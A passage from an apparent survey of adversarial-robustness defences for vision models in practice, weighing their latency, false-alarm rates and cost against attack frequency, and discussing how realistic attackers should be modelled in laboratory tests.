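The EU's AI Act also names evasion as a threat. In their 2023 survey paper, Grosse and colleagues emphasise that Article 15 asks for measures against such threats only "where appropriate", which they consider crucial because access to models varies so much between companies.

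### Post-hoc defences in products

None of these incident records, surveys or guidelines describes a vision product that uses adversarial fine-tuning, diffusion purification, a test-time defence for CLIP or randomised smoothing. Companies may use these defences without saying so, but without public accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much delay and expense they add in practice or how many false alarms they cause.

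In the 2022 survey, organisations that had experienced attacks tended to have more protective measures. These included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so having more of them doesn't imply a more robust model. The Florida team developed defences that recognise repeated patterns in conventional systems and change how AI models respond to them. These are closer to post-hoc defences, but the team tested them only in simulation and at its own site.

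Laboratory figures suggest some obstacles to using these defences in practice. In the 2023 survey, 35.8% of practitioners needed results in real time. In Su and Balogh's test, R-TPT took about 0.92 seconds per image, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 25 metres. TTC took about 0.02 seconds, in which the car would travel 0.6 metres, but it lost nearly all its robustness under adaptive attack.

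False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. The drift gate that Malik, Naseer and Khan tested sent about 10% of clean images to a further defence. If a platform received a million images a day and 100 of them carried an attack, about 99.9% of the images the gate flagged would be clean, even if it caught all 100 attacks. The platform would use most of the extra computation on clean images, and might misclassify some of them.

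A company would need to know how often attacks occur to judge whether these defences are worth their drawbacks. One FARE encoder broke even when about 27% of images were attacked. The actual share can't be calculated from incident collections, because they include only reported cases and not the total number of images processed.

### Choosing the attacker for laboratory tests

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. They examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries alone doesn't show how much human time an attack takes.

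They conclude that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This gives some support to defences such as TTC, but it doesn't justify testing them only with attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. The spammers in the field reports have no access to gradients, but they can see which inputs get through the finished system, so they can adapt to a defence without knowing that it exists.

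A more realistic test of attackers with limited knowledge would let them try inputs on the whole defended system. Grosse and colleagues recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, as well as perturbations that transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. They advise against assuming unlimited queries, because a company can easily limit them. A test of a system built on CLIP should also give attackers the public encoder and allow visible changes, such as crops and overlays, as well as small perturbations.

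Gradient-based tests are useful even if real attackers never compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the ones that work best. This search is slower but can exploit the same weaknesses.

Past incidents may be a poor guide to which methods attackers will choose next, because the effort each method takes can change. Altering an input by hand takes little effort today, while breaking a new defence has usually taken an expert's time. But AI agents can already break some published defences without an expert's help.
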